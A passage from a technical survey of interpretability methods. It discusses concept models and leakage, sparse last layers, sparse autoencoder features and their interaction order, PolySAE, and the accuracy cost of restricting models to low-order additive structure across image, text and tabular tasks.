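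Label information can also bypass the scores. In a *concept embedding model*, each concept has a vector as well as a score, and the head uses the vectors. Saralajew and colleagues trained one on the original annotations, and it identified 67.5% of species, while a linear classifier that used only its concept scores identified 52.2%. *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024) describes a text model whose output has the form of a linear equation in the concept scores. However, neural networks compute the weights and the constant afresh for every text. The constant can depend on all the concept vectors at once, so in principle it could determine much of the decision.

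### Using fewer features

A sum over learned features is also easier to inspect if each class uses only a few of them. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept ResNet-50's features and refitted its last layer with the elastic net, a method that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This reduced the number of features used for each ImageNet class from 2,048 to roughly 20–30, while accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24%. Accuracy fell more on a set of photographs of ten kinds of place, from 83.3% to 77.4%.

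The largest weights describe the sparse layer much better than the original one. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights for each ImageNet class, the original layer's accuracy fell to 58.46%, while the sparse layer reached 69.78%. They also showed people pictures of five features the model used for a class, along with each feature's weight, and asked which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. People chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original, compared with 33% for guessing.

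They used the same method to examine a language model that its developers had trained not to count words about religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of a toxic comment. The sparse layer showed that the model now counted these words as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to one toxic comment lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, which changed its classification.

The original and sparse layers both have order one over the same features. Sparsity reduces the number of terms but does not limit the computation inside each one. Someone still has to work out what each feature responds to.

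Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, combine sparse features with names that pathologists supply. Their model, ProtoMIL, classifies pathology slides in four steps:

1. A pretrained network turns each tile of 256 × 256 pixels into 512 numbers.
2. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite such numbers as a sum of a few features from a larger dictionary, turns them into activations of 2,048 possible concepts.
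3. Pathologists look at the ten tiles that activate each concept most strongly and give the concept a name.
4. An attention module weights the tiles, and a linear classifier adds up the weighted activations.

Only 74 of the 2,048 concepts were ever active in 7.7 million training tiles, and about ten were active in each tile. A pathologist judged that 75% of the concepts found in breast cancer slides and 86% of those in prostate slides represented a single feature of the tissue.

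With h_{p,i} for the activation of concept *i* in tile *p*, and a_p for the tile's attention weight, the logit for class *c* is

ℓ_c = b_c + Σᵢ Σ_p w_{c,i} a_p h_{p,i}

The formula gives every concept an exact contribution, but the attention weight a_p comes from a softmax over all the tiles, as in Additive MIL. ProtoMIL is therefore linear in its concepts only while these weights stay fixed, and it doesn't have interaction order one over either concepts or tiles.

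ProtoMIL was 90.7% accurate on the breast cancer slides and 91.6% on the prostate slides. The most accurate ordinary model in the comparison reached 93.8% and 93.9%. Some of ProtoMIL's most influential concepts represented blurred areas and tissue borders, which have no diagnostic value. After Sun and colleagues switched off such concepts and retrained the classifier, accuracy rose to 92.6% on breast slides and stayed at 91.6% on prostate slides, but the AUC fell slightly on both.

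### Auditing and correcting named concepts

Defenders of concept models can argue that named concepts are useful even if the encoder is unrestricted. If a model grades a knee X-ray partly on "bone spur", a radiologist can look for the spur, correct the score and see how the grade changes. With an additive head, the correction changes the logit by the concept's weight times the change in its score, whatever the other concepts' scores are, so the radiologist can audit the last step of the decision.

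Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted X-ray concepts with a radiologist's values. With the three-layer head, replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Corrections helped less with a linear head, and Koh and colleagues couldn't explain why. An additive head makes the effect of a correction easy to predict, but this result suggests that additivity doesn't make corrections more effective.

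Named concepts can also make a model less dependent on accidental cues. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, and the jointly trained concept model misclassified 48%.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) also defends some leakage. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. An independently trained model with only 22 bird concepts reached 47.6% accuracy. Adding 500 unnamed units raised this to 73.3%, again with a linear head. Training also penalised errors that remained after every named concept had been set to its correct value, which encouraged the head to use the named concepts properly. Correcting concepts still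 improved predictions, and on average 4.3 of the five largest weights for a species were the same as in the model without the extra units.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information stays separate from the part of the representation that a correction changes. This is a good argument for using such a model with a human expert. But it doesn't help much with enumeration, because the 500 unnamed units still need checking, and Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the named concepts only partly explain the predictions.

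Auditing a model through named concepts also requires labels that describe what is visible in each input. The majority-vote bird labels agree with the original annotations for only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Saralajew and colleagues found that, with majority-vote labels, BagNet-33's scores for body concepts peaked near the correct part of the bird in only 18% of cases, compared with 46% with the original annotations. Many of the scores with majority-vote labels peaked on the head, which is a good guide to the species. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of the 123 papers they reviewed used the bird dataset, so these labels affect much of the evidence about concept models.

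The encoder also needs its own validation. Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, used a vision-language model to score named concepts and found that tiles of fat cells scored highly for "fibrous tissue". So they asked a pathologist to check high-scoring tiles for every concept, and dropped the concepts whose tiles didn't match. Small error rates add up when a decision depends on many concepts. If each of the 27 Sudoku concepts is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the model rejects about 24% of valid grids.

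Concept accuracy alone can't rule out leakage, so an auditor also has to change the evidence for a concept and check whether its score changes. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that each concept described. In a concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on average, compared with about 0.017 for blurring a random area, yet it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Leakage can also make it unsafe to correct a concept's score. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. If the grade score also carries hidden information about whether the cancer has spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

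Limiting each encoder to the relevant part of the input prevents it from leaking information about the rest. This is easy in Sudoku, where an encoder for one row needs only nine cells and can't leak anything about the other 72. If the cells arrive as digits, a computer can test the encoder on all 387 million possible rows. For a bird's wing, the model first has to find the wing in the photograph, and that step becomes part of the encoder that needs checking.

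## Interaction order among sparse autoencoder features

People choose a concept model's concepts before training, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is used to find units in an existing network. People who talk about enumerating what a language model represents usually mean SAE features. Interactions can occur when the network computes these features from text, when the features combine into an activation, and when later layers turn the activation into an output. An ordinary SAE excludes interactions only in the second of these steps.

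### Why a sum of features can have a non-additive effect

An SAE works on the activation at one place in a network, such as the 768 numbers that GPT-2 Small passes from one layer to the next at each token. It computes

fᵢ(x) = σ(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The first line is the SAE's encoder, which gives each feature *i* a strength fᵢ. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation by multiplying each active feature's fixed direction dᵢ by its strength and adding the results. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the number of active features small. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with up to 98,304 features for GPT-2 Small in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. In the largest, about 44 features were active on a typical token.

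The rebuilt activation x̂ has order one over the features because the decoder only adds their contributions, but the model's output may have a higher order. Suppose two features each add 1 to the input of a later neuron, which outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1. The neuron outputs 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise, so its output has order two, like the two-switch alarm in the first section.

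The effects of features on the output are guaranteed to add up if the rest of the network computes only a weighted sum of the activation plus a constant. In a language model, the remaining layers usually contain attention and non-linear neurons, so researchers have to measure how close the effects come to adding up.

### Switching sixteen features on and off

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, made this measurement in three language models. For each prompt, they followed these steps:

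1. Choose one layer and one token position, and find the 16 SAE features with the largest activations there.
2. Draw a random subset of the 16, keeping each feature with probability ½.
3. Subtract the contributions fᵢdᵢ of the other features from the activation. Everything else stays the same, including the unselected features and the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild.
4. Run the remaining layers and record a logit, or the difference between two logits.

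Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of these subsets, fitted simple models to 256 of them and tested the models on the other 128.

The 16 switches are independent, so the functional ANOVA decomposition applies to them without the usual problems of correlated units. The *SAE additivity residual* of order *r*, or SARᵣ, is the share of the output's variance carried by terms with more than *r* features:

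SARᵣ = Σ_{|B| > r} V_B / Σ_{|B| ≥ 1} V_B

where V_B is the variance of the term for the set of features *B*. A SAR₁ of 0.05 means that one-feature effects explain 95% of the variance. The two-switch alarm, with each switch on half the time, has a SAR₁ of ⅓. SAR₁ also avoids a weakness of the patch measure that Deng and colleagues used, in which interactions of opposite sign can cancel across contexts. If a third feature reverses the sign of an interaction, the pair's term may vanish, but the three-feature term picks up the interaction and SAR₁ includes it.

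The models were Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The six tasks included repeating a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun and recalling a fact. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, with 1,000 prompts each, the median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so one-feature effects typically explained 92% to 98% of the variance. When Ma and colleagues replaced the remaining layers with a linear readout, SAR₁ fell to about 10⁻¹³, as expected.

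These low values depend partly on how far the experiment moves the activation, because any smooth function is nearly straight over a small enough range. Subtracting only half of each contribution lowered SAR₁ in eight of nine combinations. On comparisons of two numbers in a smaller model, Gemma-3 1B, the median SAR₁ also rose with the number of features, from 0.046 with 6 to 0.087 with 20. A sum over every active feature could therefore miss more than a sum over 16.

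### Comparing SAE features with rotated units

To test whether the choice of units mattered, Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 contributions into 16 mixtures that span the same space and have the same total. They then repeated the experiment, switching the mixtures on and off instead, with eight random rotations for each of 100 prompts. The table gives six of the 18 combinations, including the two with the smallest gaps. "Indirect object" means choosing which of two people in a sentence receives something.

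| Model and task | Median SAR₁, SAE features | Median SAR₁, rotated units | Prompts where SAE features beat the median rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, subject-verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, pronouns | 0.0243 | 0.1411 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, greater-than | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, factual recall | 0.0804 | 0.1377 | 90% |
| Gemma-3 4B, indirect object | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
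| Mistral-7B, greater-than | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

SAE features had the lower median in all 18 combinations, although the last row is practically a tie. This is good evidence that the amount of interaction inside a language model depends on the basis, and that the basis an SAE learns produces less interaction than a random rotation of it.

It is less clear why the SAE basis does better. The activations tested have the same average and covariance in both cases, so the difference isn't simply that the rotated units perturb the model more. But the rotations change the sizes of the individual contributions, and this alone can create interactions. Suppose only the first of four features affects a quantity *y*, raising it from 0 to 1, and the output is y². The output then equals the first feature's switch, so SAR₁ is zero. A rotation that preserves the sum of the contributions to *y* can change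 them from 1, 0, 0, 0 to ½, −½, ½, ½. Now y² contains products of every pair of switches, and SAR₁ is 27%.

SAE features could therefore have a low SAR₁ because a few of them account for most of the effect on the output, rather than because many features act separately. Either would make the model easier to interpret, but only the second would show that many important features can safely be studied one at a time.

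### What pairs add

For 16 features, a model with a constant and one effect per feature has 17 coefficients. Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs raises this to 137. Ma and colleagues measured *rank fidelity*, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs on held-out subsets. Adding the pair terms raised it in all 18 combinations and increased the mean from 0.9782 to 0.9959. When they used each model to pick the subset with the highest output, the pair terms reduced the average shortfall below the best available choice from 2.7% to 0.5% of the output's range.

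Because more coefficients usually allow a closer fit, Ma and colleagues also replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen three-feature terms. These models ranked the subsets less well than the pairwise model in every combination. Pairs explained 87% of the variance left by one-feature effects for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, but only 28% for greater-than comparisons in Gemma-3 4B. These shares are less reliable than the rankings. Across fresh samples of subsets, SAR₁ for a typical prompt varied by about 14%, and rank fidelity by less than 0.4%.

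Interactions were much stronger in a steering experiment, where Ma and colleagues added feature directions to the activations instead of removing them. They used 16 published directions, each at a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. One-feature effects left 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding pair effects still left 39%. Adding pairs raised rank fidelity from 0.5874 to 0.7790 overall and from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42 in law.

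The steering result is hard to compare with the main one. A direction added at layer 12 passes through the changes made at later layers, which gives the directions more chances to interact. The steering experiment also measures accuracy instead of a logit, and the threshold between a right and a wrong answer can itself create interactions.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports another non-additive effect, in a model of single cells trained on gene activity. Removing two related SAE features together had less effect than the sum of removing each one separately, and none of the 20 pairs had an effect greater than that sum. Testing features one at a time can therefore be misleading. If either of two features is enough to produce a behaviour, removing only one changes little, so both can look unimportant.

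### Moving the interactions into the encoder

SAR₁ also depends on where the SAE is in the network. In Mistral-7B, the median SAR₁ for repeating a name fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. Ma and colleagues found that SAR₁ fell from early to late layers in eight of nine comparisons. It also fell in eight of nine for the rotated units, so part of the drop comes from having fewer layers left in which features can interact.

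As with the last layer of ResNet-50, using late features as input units moves interactions into the encoder, where SAR₁ doesn't measure them, so the whole model is no simpler. If the raw input is text, the encoder for a layer-24 feature includes all of the language model's computation up to layer 24, as well as the SAE's own encoder.

The experiment starts after the features have been computed, so it provides no information about the interaction order of the computation that produced them. It also changes the activation at only one position in one layer, so it doesn't measure interactions between features at different tokens.

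### Putting products in the decoder

An ordinary SAE represents an activation as a sum, whether or not a sum is the most natural description. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder but let the decoder multiply features. With zᵢ for the strength of feature *i*, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢ aᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼ bᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖ gᵢⱼₖ

where aᵢ, bᵢⱼ and gᵢⱼₖ are directions for single features, pairs and triples. The activation can therefore have order three over the features. If training sets λ₂ and λ₃ to zero, PolySAE becomes an ordinary SAE.

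The main example in the PolySAE paper is the word "Starbucks". PolySAE can represent it with a "star" feature, a "coffee" feature and a direction that appears only when both are active. An ordinary SAE must either add a separate "Starbucks" feature or represent the name the same way as any text that happens to mention both a star and coffee.

A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each. PolySAE instead gives each feature a list of numbers, typically 64. For a pair, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and uses the 64 products as weights on 64 shared directions. It handles triples the same way. This adds about 3% to the parameter count of an SAE for GPT-2 Small.

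SAEs with product terms had about the same reconstruction error as ordinary SAEs with the same number of features, but their individual features were better at identifying topics, sentiment and other properties of a text. In one type of SAE for GPT-2 Small, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 67.1% to 77.9%. For the same type in Gemma-2-2B, the largest model that Koromilas and colleagues tried, it rose only from 67.7% to 68.4%.

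Koromilas and colleagues also checked whether the product terms merely reflect which features tend to occur together. A pair's interaction strength correlated at only 0.06 with how often the two features were active together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of features in an ordinary SAE. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a language model, rate how well each of 70,000 interactions matched a concept built from its two features, and it scored 8,550 of them (12%) above 0.9. Whether 12% is high depends on how often the model would score random pairs above 0.9.

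The PolySAE steering test added the directions of two features, such as "Canada" and "oil", to GPT-2's activations and checked whether a target word, here "Keystone" (the name of a pipeline), became more likely. PolySAE did better than an ordinary SAE for 21 of 27 concepts. The test added only the two single-feature directions, aᵢ + aⱼ, and none of the product terms, so it shows that training with products can improve the single-feature directions but is weaker evidence for the products themselves.

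PolySAE makes some interactions visible, which adds them to the list of things an enumeration has to check. Koromilas and colleagues found 292,361 pairs with a non-negligible interaction among the 10,000 most active features. Checking these pairs at one minute each would take 203 days, far less than checking all 50 million pairs. However, these interactions concern only how features form an activation, and later layers can still make features interact.

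### Six features or nine

Adding a "Starbucks" feature makes the dictionary larger but lowers the interaction order, because one feature replaces a product of "star" and "coffee". Leask and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a network that represents coloured shapes, with three possible colours and three possible shapes. One SAE could learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. Another could learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, and represent a blue square with one.

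Suppose the model gives a warning only for blue squares. The warning has order two over the six features, because neither "blue" nor "square" alone is enough, but order one over the nine features, because "blue square" is a single feature. Every function of colour and shape has order one over the nine features, since each coloured shape has its own feature and the function can give it any value.

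The larger dictionary makes the function additive but no simpler. Any function of colour and shape is a table of nine numbers. The nine-feature description lists these numbers directly, while the six-feature description uses one constant, two numbers for colour, two for shape and four for their interaction. If the function has no interactions, the six-feature description needs only five numbers, but the nine-feature description still has nine entries and doesn't show that colour and shape act separately.

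The trade becomes much steeper with more attributes. Suppose an input has five attributes with ten possible values each. A dictionary can have one feature for each value, one for each full combination, or something in between:

| One feature for each | Features in the dictionary | Active at once | Highest possible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a single attribute | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Combination within two pairs of attributes, and value of the fifth | 210 | 3 | 3 |
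| Combination within a group of three and a group of two | 1,100 | 2 | 2 |
| Combination of all five | 100,000 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, the highest possible order equals the number of features active at once. SAE training keeps that number small, so with a large dictionary, training favors replacing interactions with combined features, even if the network keeps the attributes separate. A low order over a very large dictionary may therefore result from how the SAE was trained.

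Combined features also make unfamiliar inputs harder to handle. Suppose a model's output depends on interactions between at most two attributes. With 50 features, 856 numbers describe the model completely: one constant, 45 numbers for single attributes and 810 for pairs. These also determine the output for combinations that never occurred in training. With 100,000 features, one for each combination, someone has to inspect each combination separately, and an SAE will not have learned a feature for a combination missing from its training data. Aug-GAM's dictionary of phrases likewise has no entries for phrases it was not built from.

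### Whether training finds one set of features

If every SAE found the same features, one could treat those features as the network's own units and report the interaction order over them. Leask and colleagues tested whether they do. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit can be broken into smaller ones.

*Stitching* tests whether an SAE is complete by adding features to it from a larger SAE. If the smaller SAE already has the information in a feature, adding that feature makes reconstruction worse because the same content now appears twice. If the feature is new, reconstruction usually improves. In a comparison of GPT-2 Small SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger SAE had no close match in the smaller one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its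 error by almost 10%.

The smaller dictionary was incomplete, since the larger one contained new features. Many of the larger one's other features were finer versions of features in the smaller dictionary, and some resembled several of those features at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the feature directions of another SAE. They rewrote each direction in a dictionary of 49,152 features as a sum of about four directions from a smaller dictionary of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein split into directions for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini saw only descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

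The 2,304 items also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, as one would expect if larger SAEs combine the features of smaller ones, as in the coloured shapes. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. Its sums also describe directions rather than effects, so they don't show whether the language model processes "Einstein" as one unit or as an interaction among the parts.

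It is less clear whether a network has a unique set of SAE features. Leask and colleagues found a close match for 94% of features between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. However, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies in which the features were highly sensitive to training settings and the random starting point. Even the 94% match rate would not give a network a definite interaction order, because someone still has to choose the dictionary size.

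### Tests against random features

Korznikov and colleagues ask whether the usual tests can tell learned features from partly random ones. In their *frozen-decoder* SAE, every feature direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns. In a *soft-frozen* SAE, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A third baseline freezes the encoder instead. They trained all three baselines with 73,728 features on activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared them with normally trained SAEs.

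| Test | Best baseline | Normal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Can a language model predict from a description when a feature is active? | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Can a single feature identify a concept? | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Can changing features edit one fact and leave others alone? | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These scores suggest that features can look meaningful without having the right directions. However, soft-frozen directions are only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length 0.6 at right angles to it. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random start is nearly at right angles to any particular target, so a soft-frozen feature can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that target. Completely frozen directions did clearly worse on editing facts, with scores of 0.57 to 0.62, but matched a normal SAE at identifying concepts in one setting, where both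 scored 0.70.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a more direct test on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 43%. The failure isn't inevitable, since TopK recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common.

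Such a mismatch would also affect the interaction order. A function that is additive over the true features can have interactions over an SAE's features if the SAE has mixed several true features together. A function that has interactions over the true features can also be additive over the SAE's features, as the coloured shapes show. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

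*SAE-Audit* (2026) finds a clearer difference between SAE features and random directions in a study of text about clinical trials. Passages written to match one feature's name activated a different SAE feature in only 2–4% of cases, compared with 36–66% for neurons and random directions. But about half of the random directions were active on any given token. SAEs with frozen directions are a harder comparison because their features are also sparse.

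SAR₁ has so far been tested only in the easier kind of comparison, with rotated units, which are mixtures that were not trained to be sparse or readable. The choice of features may also matter. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of the total activation tend to be harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. Ma and colleagues chose the 16 most active features on each prompt, so their nearly additive units may include many of the features that are hardest to interpret.

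## What a small accuracy cost shows

Many of the experiments in earlier sections compare a low-order model with an ordinary one and report how much accuracy the low-order model loses. The *accuracy cost* is the accuracy of an unrestricted model minus that of the best model restricted to a given order over given units. For units *U* and order *k*,

cost(U, k) = A − max A(f)

where A is the unrestricted model's accuracy and the maximum is over all models *f* of order at most *k* over *U*.

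The accuracy cost also depends on the task and the test distribution, because accuracy is an average over test inputs for one task, and on the capacity of each term, meaning how complicated a function of its units the term can be. A weighted sum of pixel values and a sum of arbitrary functions, each of one pixel's value, both have order one, but the second can fit more.

### Why larger units lower the cost

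Merging units can't raise the accuracy cost at a given order, as long as each term can be any function of its units. By the grouping bound, a model of order *k* over the small units has order at most *k* over the merged ones. Every model allowed with the small units is therefore still allowed after merging, so the best allowed model is at least as accurate as before. Once the whole input is one unit, every model has order one and the cost is zero. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) makes the same point about tabular data, where a sum that includes a term in all the columns has the same capacity as the unrestricted model that computes that term.

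An accuracy loss of only two percentage points in an order-one model means little, because larger input units can reduce the loss to zero. A curve of accuracy loss against unit size is more informative, since it shows how small the units can get before accuracy suffers.

The rule covers only merging, and a 33-pixel tile isn't a union of 17-pixel tiles, so moving from one grid to the other could increase the drop in accuracy. The rule also concerns the best possible model, which training may not find. A published drop compares two trained models. It is too high if the low-order model is worse than the best possible low-order model, and too low, or even negative, if the unrestricted model is worse than the best possible unrestricted model.

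### Images in different units

MNIST's images of handwritten digits are 28 by 28 pixels, small enough for models whose units are single pixels. *Estimating Maximally Probable Constrained Relations by Mathematical Programming* (2014) wrote each pixel value as eight bits and gave every bit its own weight. The resulting model is additive over pixels and misclassified 8.53% of the test digits. Approximate pairwise terms lowered the error to 3.14%. Adding three-way terms made the results worse, although a higher order can't lower the best achievable accuracy. The method approximated the terms with at most about 16,000 random features, which were probably too few for the triples.

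Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, achieved higher accuracy with pairs of pixels by using a *bilinear layer*. Each number in this layer is the product of two weighted sums of the pixels, which expands into only squares of pixels and products of two pixels. The logits therefore have order at most two. Validation accuracy was 98.05%, or 98.34% with noise added between layers during training.

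Each of these logits is a quadratic function of the pixels, so some rotation makes it additive. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg use that rotation to read the model. In the rotated units, the logit for one digit is

Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

where each vᵢ · x is a weighted sum of the pixels and λᵢ is a constant. Keeping only ten terms per digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The same network thus has order two over pixels and order one over its weighted sums (each digit needs its own set), so the same loss of accuracy is the price of order two in one description and of order one in the other.

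In an extreme case from *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained a network to decide whether an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. One squared weighted sum was enough for this task.

The accuracy lost by keeping a low order over pixels varies a lot between tasks. In SVHN, the task is again to recognise ten digits, but in photographs of house numbers. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) reports 23% accuracy for a linear model on greyscale versions, 83.8% for one bilinear layer and 86.5% for four. Ordinary networks of the same depths reached between 85.7% and 88.0%. Contrast probably explains much of the linear model's low accuracy. A house number can be light on dark or dark on light. Swapping the two reverses every pixel's effect on a weighted sum but leaves the square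 of that sum unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, *Fastfood* (2014) reports 42.3% accuracy for a linear classifier on the 3,072 colour values and 63.1% for a method in which each feature combines all of those values. *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* (2014) reports a similar accuracy for a linear classifier, 40.3%.

| Task | Units | Order | Accuracy | Comparison model | Gap in points |
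|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixels | 1 | 91.5% | 99.8% | 8.3 |
| MNIST | Pixels | 2 | 98.3% | 99.8% | 1.5 |
| SVHN | Pixels | 1 | 23% | 88.0% | 65 |
| SVHN | Pixels | 2 | 83.8% | 88.0% | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour values | 1 | 42.3% | 63.1% | 20.8 |
| ImageNet (top-5) | 17-pixel windows | 1 | 80.5% | 90.1% | 9.6 |
| ImageNet (top-5) | 33-pixel windows | 1 | 87.6% | 90.1% | 2.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50's last features | 1 | Same network | Same network | 0 |

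These gaps are rough estimates of the accuracy lost. The linear models allow only straight-line terms, and models with freely shaped curves might do better. The comparison models aren't the best possible either. For CIFAR-10, 63.1% was the best known result in 2014 for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, and convolutional networks, which use the arrangement, do much better. *Tensor Polynomial Additive Model* (2024) tested additive models on CIFAR-10 and other image sets. Its second-order models were clearly more accurate than earlier interpretable ones but much less accurate than convolutional networks such as ResNet-18.

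Training every pairwise term also takes a lot of computation. *Neural Networks and Polynomial Regression. Demystifying the Overparametrization Phenomena* (2020) counts 307,720 terms of degree one or two for a 784-pixel image when each pair of different pixels has its own term. It reduces them to 18,740 by allowing products only between nearby pixels. A model restricted in this way still has order two, but its accuracy is only a lower limit on what order-two models can achieve.

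### Columns of a table

The case for low-order models is much stronger for tabular data, because someone has already chosen meaningful columns. A *neural additive model* trains one small network for each column and adds up their outputs. A *pairwise GAM* (generalised additive model) also includes terms for pairs of columns. A plotted curve shows everything a one-column term does, and a coloured map shows the same for a two-column term.

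Even here, how readable the model is depends on the units. *Neural Additive Image Model* (2024) adds a term for an entire photograph to the terms for the columns. The sum still has order one if the photograph counts as one unit, but nobody can plot the photograph's term as a curve.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-ANOVA*, measured how accuracy changes with interaction order on five tabular datasets. They first trained an unrestricted model, then fitted a sum of low-order terms to its outputs. To choose the terms, they estimated how the joint effect of a set of columns varies with the remaining columns. If it doesn't vary, they could drop every larger term containing that set.

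| Data | Columns | Measure | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 8 | Error | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.165 | 0.164 |
| Age of abalone (a shellfish) | 10 | Error | 0.435 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.432 |
| German credit | 61 | AUC | 0.778 | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.787 |
| Online news | 58 | AUC | 0.714 | 0.713 | 0.720 | 0.723 |
| Letter recognition | 16 | AUC | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

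Error is roughly the share of variance the model leaves unexplained, so lower is better, while higher is better for AUC. On four of the five tables, a model limited to pairwise interactions is nearly as accurate as the unrestricted one. On the abalone data, the third-order model is more accurate than the unrestricted one, so its accuracy cost is negative, but the difference is well within the variation between runs.

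House prices are the exception, with a clear improvement at each order. Latitude and longitude are the two most important columns in the fitted model. The effect of a place on prices probably isn't just a north–south effect plus an east–west effect, so the model needs a term that uses both columns. Merging them into one unit, "location", would reduce that term to order one, and a term that combines location with income would drop from order three to order two. A reader could still inspect the location term as a map, so larger units don't have to be less readable.

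The credit data has 61 columns, which give 1,891 possible terms of order one or two and 559,736 of order up to four. Choi and colleagues' screening kept only 58 terms when the maximum order was two and 115 when it was four.

They also tried pairwise models on other units. To predict gender from photographs of celebrities, they used the scores that a ResNet-18 gave to named attributes such as "wearing lipstick". A pairwise model of these scores was 98.3% accurate, compared with 98.4% for an unrestricted network that used the same scores. The restriction to pairs therefore made little difference, but it didn't apply to the ResNet-18 that computed the scores. For the film reviews in SST-2, with words as units, a pairwise model reached an AUC of only 0.914 even with 11,753 terms for single words and 107,416 for pairs, compared with 0.971 for DistilBERT.

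### Recognising image generators from small tiles

On some tasks, small parts of an image are enough. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) presents a system that identifies which of 25 image generators produced a picture. It cuts the picture into tiles of 64 by 64 pixels, scores each with a small convolutional network and averages the logits. When the tiles don't overlap, as in a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the system has order one over tiles.

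The system was 91.94% accurate with one tile per picture, 97.56% with four, 98.17% with 16 and 98.94% with up to 256. Guessing would give 4%. Accuracy improves because each tile provides another noisy estimate of the same answer, and averaging the estimates removes much of the noise. Interactions between tiles don't contribute, because the system has none.

The network relies on fine texture. When Livne and colleagues filtered out the lower half of the spatial frequency range, which carries most of what a person sees, accuracy was still 46.1%, but it fell to 13.8% when they filtered out the upper half. Shuffling 8-by-8-pixel blocks within each tile brought accuracy close to chance.

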